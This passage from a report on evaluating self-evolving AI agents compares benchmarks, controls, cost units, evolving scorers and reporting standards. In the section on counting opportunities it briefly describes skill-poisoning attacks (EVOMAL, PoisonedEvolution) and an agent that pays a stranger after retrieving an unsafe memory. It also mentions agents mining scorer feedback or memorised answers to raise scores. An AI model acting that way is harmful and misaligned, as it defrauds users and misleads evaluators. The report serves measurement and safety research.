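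The 13.7-point gain from the other model's library is evidence of skill reuse, not of GPT-5.6-sol's own self-evolution. It still suggests a practical remedy for developers, which is to have one model write the library and another use it.

An agent that has improved at its tasks may not have become any better at improving agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested this by comparing an agent produced by 50 steps of self-improvement with the original. Each tried to improve the same starting agent in three separate runs of 50 steps. The agents produced by the improved agent scored 0.780 on average, and those produced by the original scored 0.782.

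## Why there is no standard suite and scores are hard to compare

Jiang's November 2026 survey lists 30 benchmarks for self-evolving agents, all but three of them from 2026. Agents work with images, screens or robots in 13 of the benchmarks and only with text in the other 17. The list still leaves out EdgeBench, EvoPolicyGym and SEAGym. Few benchmarks for self-evolving agents include the controls needed to separate learning from retrying.

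Jiang's survey compares the first 13 in detail.

| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests the agent on held-out goals | 8 |
| Reports at least one kind of cost | 7 |
| Gives the agent feedback from the scorer that produces the reported result | 5 |
| Runs a matched-budget baseline | 4 |
| Retests earlier tasks to measure retention | 1 |

Of the 13 benchmarks, only SEAR, PhysRSI-eval, MMG2Skill-Bench and Flex-RSI have a matched-budget baseline. In Flex-RSI, whose 24 tasks include robot simulation and image generation, editing the harness raised the test score in six of seven paired runs. SelfImprove-Bench is the only one of the 13 that retests earlier tasks to measure retention, but several text-only benchmarks measure it, including PATH-Bench, EvoHarnessBench and EvoPathBench. A buyer can therefore find scores for retention, cost and safety in separate benchmarks, but usually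 for different agents.

New benchmarks tend to be built to fill gaps in earlier ones. In SEA-Eval, Jiang and colleagues write that their design allows direct observation of learning across tasks "for the first time". StreamBench and LifelongAgentBench had already run agents through ordered streams, so the claim is more accurate for SEA-Eval's tracking of token use than for its use of streams. Two months later, Zheng and colleagues introduced SEAGym, partly because existing benchmarks did not cover repeated practice on the same tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* then criticized recent benchmarks for averaging several abilities together at each checkpoint. These criticisms are reasonable, but each led to another benchmark with its own tasks and rules.

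### Eight causes of fragmentation

Papers define self-evolution differently, so they disagree on which tests count. SEA-Eval does not consider an agent that resets between tasks to be evolving, which rules out the single-task runs in EdgeBench. SEAGym, however, treats learning within one task as a valid setting. Jiang's stricter definition also excludes benchmarks where agents learn only from demonstrations supplied by others.

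Benchmarks also differ in which updates they permit. SEAR lets agents change weights, memory and skills, while MC-EvoBench tests memory alone, so the best agent in one might not be eligible for the other. Scores depend on the rule for accepting updates too. Jiang describes a robot experiment in which success fell from 40% to 0% over 20 rounds when the agent kept every revision. When the agent kept only revisions that beat the current version, success on held-out tests rose from 51% to 67%. The starting levels differ, so the comparison isn't exact.

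The feedback agents receive ranges from a video of a failed attempt to a detailed score from a hidden judge. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) warns that an agent can use repeated live feedback as a source of answers. Five benchmarks give the agent feedback from the same scorer that produces the reported results, so gains on them are hard to compare with gains under a scorer the agent never sees.

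Benchmarks report cost in different units that can't be converted into one another. Of the seven benchmarks in Jiang's table that report a cost, five measure it in tokens, PhysRSI-eval in physical steps, and MC-EvoBench in model calls and game steps. Even token counts can differ. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) counts each output token as five input tokens because output costs more. An agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million has used 11 million by a plain count and 15 million by this weighted count.

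Long runs make it hard to add an agent to an existing comparison. Three 12-hour attempts at each of the 134 tasks in *EdgeBench* take 4,824 hours, or about 200 days if they run one after another. Other teams can use only the 51 public tasks, which still take 1,836 hours. ByteDance's own team also had to keep its 72-hour test small because of limited resources.

Tasks become less useful as tests when their answers spread or models learn their quirks. Jiang cites robot models that scored above 90% on a benchmark called LIBERO but 0% after other researchers changed details of its tasks. A self-evolving agent is especially exposed because it can save a memorised answer and reuse it. Replacing the tasks helps, but the new scores can't be compared with older ones unless someone runs the same agents on both sets.

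Base models change before studies finish. Iacob and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for most of their experiments but GPT-6 Astra for one set of programming tasks. In another experiment, they matched the results of *Hyperagents* at about a quarter of the cost, but with a different model, so the saving may come from the model, the method or both. A harness evolved with one model also may not suit another. In SEAGym, a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised that model's score on held-out tasks by 5.5 points but lowered GLM-5.1's by 7.3. These changes amount to only three and four tasks out of 55, but they show why a team can't assume that a gain will carry over to another model.

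Human help is the hardest condition to reproduce. Another team can download the same tasks, but it can't recreate the help a particular clerk gave on a particular day. Replaying the clerk's recorded corrections wouldn't work either, because a different agent makes different mistakes. Robot studies have a similar problem with resets, and Jiang argues that a matched budget should include them. Otherwise, the evolving robot may have had more help than the baseline.

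### Counting the same opportunities

Two percentages can have the same name but count different things. Chen and colleagues argue that safety rates are comparable only if they count the same outcome, at the same stage, over the same set of opportunities, and this rule also applies to results outside safety.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 emails, of which 40 request a payment. In 8 of those cases it retrieves an unsafe note from its memory, and in 4 of the 8 it pays a stranger. An evaluator could correctly report its rate of unsafe payments as 0.4% of emails, 10% of payment requests or 50% of cases where it retrieved the note.

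Using the same formula for every agent does not fully solve this, because self-evolving agents create some of their own opportunities. A second agent might retrieve an unsafe note 20 times and pay a stranger 5 times. Its rate per retrieval is 25%, half the first agent's, but it made more unsafe payments. A report should therefore give the numbers of events and opportunities as well as the percentage.

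Two studies of attacks on skill-writing agents, both described by Chen and colleagues, show how a headline figure can mislead. EVOMAL plants malicious patterns in skills and measures the share of tasks after which the agent has saved a new skill that copies one. The rate was 20% to 42% across six models, each tested on 153 tasks. The highest figure, 86.7%, covers one model on a group of 15 tasks. PoisonedEvolution feeds agents false experience, and in one system 546 of 600 attempts (91%) produced a corrupted skill. That count ends before any agent uses the skill. The two studies count different steps towards harm, so the 91% does not show that PoisonedEvolution's attack is more dangerous than EVOMAL's.

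Averages of task success have the same problem. An agent that solves 90 of 100 office tasks and 2 of 10 robot tasks has solved 84% of all tasks. If the tester instead averages the success rates for the two kinds of task, the agent scores 55%. The first figure suits a company whose work has the same mix of tasks as the test, while the second makes failure on the smaller group easier to see because both groups count equally.

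### When the scorer changes too

Some systems improve the scorer along with the agent. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine does this for work that no program can check, such as writing scientific papers. One part of the system writes papers and another reviews them. The search runs in stages called epochs, and one frozen reviewer judges every paper within an epoch.

Meanwhile, the system develops rival reviewers and tests them on real papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of an epoch, a rival takes over if it does better than the current reviewer on this fixed set. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer and rescores saved papers as needed. If it kept the old scores, it would be ranking some writers by one standard and some by another.

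Acceptance rates depend heavily on the choice of reviewer. The table shows how often four AI reviewers accepted papers that two AI writers produced from searches of similar cost.

| Reviewer | Writer developed with a fixed reviewer | Writer developed with changing reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from an earlier AI-scientist project | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-reviewer search | 64% | 81% |
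| Reviewer evolved to be stricter with AI papers | 10% | 29% |

Suppose a report gave only the first writer's 64% and the second writer's 29%, without naming the reviewers. The second writer would look less than half as good, although all four reviewers preferred it. A version number for the scorer prevents this mistake. If $S(a,v)$ is the score of agent $a$ under scorer version $v$, the change between two reports is

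$$S(a_1,v_1)-S(a_0,v_0)=\left[S(a_1,v_1)-S(a_0,v_1)\right]+\left[S(a_0,v_1)-S(a_0,v_0)\right]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the agents under the new scorer, and the second is the effect of changing scorers. The apparent 35-point drop combines a 19-point improvement in the writer with a 54-point drop from the stricter reviewer. The calculation requires rescoring the old agent's work, so teams need to save outputs as well as scores.

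A scorer with a version number can still be unfair. Iacob and colleagues also evolved an agent that writes mathematical proofs. It averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from a panel of three graders, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. One of the graders had evolved alongside the agent in the same search, and without that grader's scores the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The agent's lead was small compared with the uncertainty in either score and depended on that grader.

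### One score, minimum standards or separate results

Even with fixed scorers, a standard suite would have to present several measures together. The obvious method is a weighted average,

$$\text{combined score}=\sum_k w_k x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the score on measure $k$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Suppose agents J, K and L have scores from 0 to 100 on four measures, with higher scores better. For cost, a bill of $0 earns 100 and a bill of $1,000 earns 0.

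| | Agent J | Agent K | Agent L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation speed | 90 | 70 | 55 |
| Autonomy | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| Safety | 50 | 75 | 95 |
| Cost | 60 ($400) | 65 ($350) | 70 ($300) |
| Combined: speed 30%, autonomy 25%, safety 20%, cost 25% | **70.75** | 69.75 | 69.25 |
| Combined: 25% each | 68.75 | 70.00 | **71.25** |
| First weights, but a $500 bill earns 0 for cost | 60.75 | 61.00 | **61.75** |

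With the first set of weights, J ranks first and L ranks last. Moving just 5 percentage points of weight from speed to safety reverses the ranking. Changing the cost scale while keeping the original weights also reverses it, even though each agent costs the same as before. Neither set of weights is unreasonable, and the margins are small enough that chance could also change the order.

A combined score also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. With the first weights, J could lose 10 points on safety and keep its total by gaining 7 on speed. A company whose agent makes payments to strangers would probably reject that trade.

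Minimum standards avoid this problem. If the company requires a safety score of at least 70, J is ruled out however fast it learns, and the company can choose between K and L on other grounds. But a small difference in scores near the cutoff can then decide whether an agent passes or fails. If K's 75 came from 100 safety tests, its true rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 82%, so K may not meet the standard. A careful tester would run more tests on agents near the cutoff or require the lower end of the range to be at least 70.

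The third option is to publish a profile of all the results and leave the choice to the reader. This keeps the most information and does not need weights, but it produces no winner unless one agent is best at everything. Developers can also advertise only the results that make their agent look good. For most purposes, a profile with minimum standards for safety seems the best compromise. A company can still calculate a weighted average for internal use, with weights that reflect its own costs and risks.

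### One shared suite or several specialised ones

A single suite would let every team run the same tasks under the same rules. Developers would find it harder to pick a benchmark that favors their method, and teams could share the cost of running baselines. Failures would also be easier to interpret. Currently, when GEPA, for example, retains old skills in one benchmark but loses them in another, researchers have to work out whether the method, the tasks or the learning schedule explains the difference.

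The case for specialised suites is that agents learn differently in different kinds of work. For example, training a model on the majority vote among its own answers works when the answers are short, but Jiang points out that it doesn't work for robot movements, because two different movements can't easily count as the same vote. Across 19,635 scored turns, *EvoLink-Bench* found that the benefits of self-evolution varied between domains and even between task streams. An average over finance, robotics and mathematics might therefore describe none of them well.

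If a single suite became popular, developers would also optimize their agents for it. In one SEAGym experiment, an agent that practised only on questions from one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, improved for three rounds but scored 0% on every test by the end of the fifth. An otherwise similar agent that also practised on command-line tasks broke down after the fourth round but recovered by the end. Each result is from one run, so the mixture of tasks may not explain the second agent's recovery.

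The two positions are compatible if teams share the procedure instead of the tasks. Finance and robotics benchmarks could keep their own problems but record updates, costs and checkpoints in the same way.

### SEAGym as an attempt at common ground

SEAGym takes roughly this approach. It is built on Harbor, an existing system for running agents in isolated computing environments, and turns ordinary Harbor tasks into practice batches, validation tests, held-out tests and replays. To test a new learning method, a team writes a small amount of code that connects it to two steps, attempting tasks and making updates. SEAGym controls which tasks the method receives and when the tests happen, but leaves the way it learns unchanged.

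Zheng and colleagues compared ACE (written advice), AHE (harness edits) and TF-GRPO using the same base model. TF-GRPO makes several attempts at each practice task, compares them and stores the lessons. The table shows gains in percentage points at the checkpoint that did best on the validation tasks.

| Method | 35 validation tasks | 55 held-out tasks of a familiar kind | 80 held-out tasks in other subjects |
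|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +17.1 | +9.1 | +6.3 |
| ACE | +2.9 | +3.6 | +2.5 |
| TF-GRPO | +17.1 | +3.6 | −2.5 |

AHE and TF-GRPO tie on the validation tasks but differ on the others, which supports reporting the tests separately. But the differences are small in absolute terms. AHE solved five more tasks than before on each held-out set, and TF-GRPO solved two fewer in the other subjects.

A final score would also hide how unevenly AHE improved. In a replay of the 80 practice tasks, it solved 34 before learning and 43 at the end, but only 6 after its fourth round, when a faulty edit broke the way the harness passed messages. The next round fixed the fault. At the end, AHE solved 13 tasks it had failed before learning and failed 4 it had solved.

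But a shared procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison. All three methods practised in batches of 20 tasks. When Zheng and colleagues tried other sizes with AHE, it gained only 2 points on the familiar held-out tasks with batches of 40, and lost 15 points with batches of 10 and 16 points with batches of 80. The main comparison used the only size at which AHE made a large gain, and the other two methods were not tested at other sizes, which might have suited them better. Chance may explain part of the pattern, since most sizes had only one run. Before any learning, the starting agent's validation score varied from 37.1% to 42.9% between these runs, a difference of two tasks. A fairer comparison would tune each method's batch size on validation tasks within the same budget.

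SEAGym's first experiments also cover only command-line tasks and exam questions, and only agents whose weights stay fixed. Some usage records are missing, including the tokens ACE used for updates and TF-GRPO's running time. The recorded times omit some update and queueing time. If a system designed for common records can't recover these figures afterwards, teams using separate systems will have even more trouble, so it is important to decide what to record before a run begins.

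Researchers agree more on what to check than on which tasks to use. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares studies by whether they have independent tests, control resources, test transfer and run for several rounds. Jiang's table has similar columns. A common standard could start with these checks and leave each field to choose its own tasks.

### The minimum to report

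Another team needs enough detail to tell whether a different score comes from a different agent or a different test. The table lists the minimum detail needed, with SEAGym's main AHE run as an example.

| Item | What to state | Example: AHE in SEAGym, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Base model and version; settings; starting harness; what the agent may change and what the tester erases | DeepSeek-V4-Flash; can change prompts, tools, memory and other parts of the harness |
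| Tasks and schedule | Task list and order; batch size; number of passes; when updates and tests happen | 80 practice tasks, five passes, batches of 20, one update per batch |
| Feedback | What the agent sees, and whether the reported scorer supplies it | Scores, errors and records from practice tasks; nothing from validation or final tests |
| Scorer | Version; any changes during the study; saved outputs for rescoring | The automatic checks supplied with each set of tasks |
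| Results | Events and opportunities; excluded cases; scores at every checkpoint | 22 of 55 familiar held-out tasks before learning, 27 of 55 after |
| Controls | Baselines and their budgets; number of complete runs | One main run, compared with the agent before learning |
| Cost | Learning, use and testing separately, in original units; prices and dates if in money | 1,054 million tokens on tasks and 78 million on updates; about 14 hours of recorded task time |
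| Human help | Number, type and minutes of interventions; resets; rejected updates | No entry in the paper's list of settings |

The last row should be filled in even when nobody intervened, because readers can't tell whether a blank means zero interventions or missing data. A safety report also needs to state whether each task was possible and whether it was permitted, so that other teams can tell a sensible refusal from a failure.

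If an AI agent runs the experiment, the report should describe that agent as well as the one being tested. In GDPevo, a separate agent prepares files, matches each skill file with the right tests, and restarts failed runs. Zhou and colleagues point out that a weaker agent in this role might attach the wrong skill to a test, which would lower the tested agent's score. They recommend keeping the model, instructions, permissions and retry rules of the agent running the experiment the same throughout a comparison.

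Publishing the raw records lets other researchers correct for some differences between reports. They can recalculate a rate with a different denominator or apply a new scorer to old answers, but they can't recover a checkpoint that nobody saved or find out what a supervisor would have done with a different agent. If two reports differ only in the base model, their scores show how much the model matters for that agent and those tasks, but if the feedback, budget and scorer also differ, researchers can't tell from the scores which of these caused the gap.
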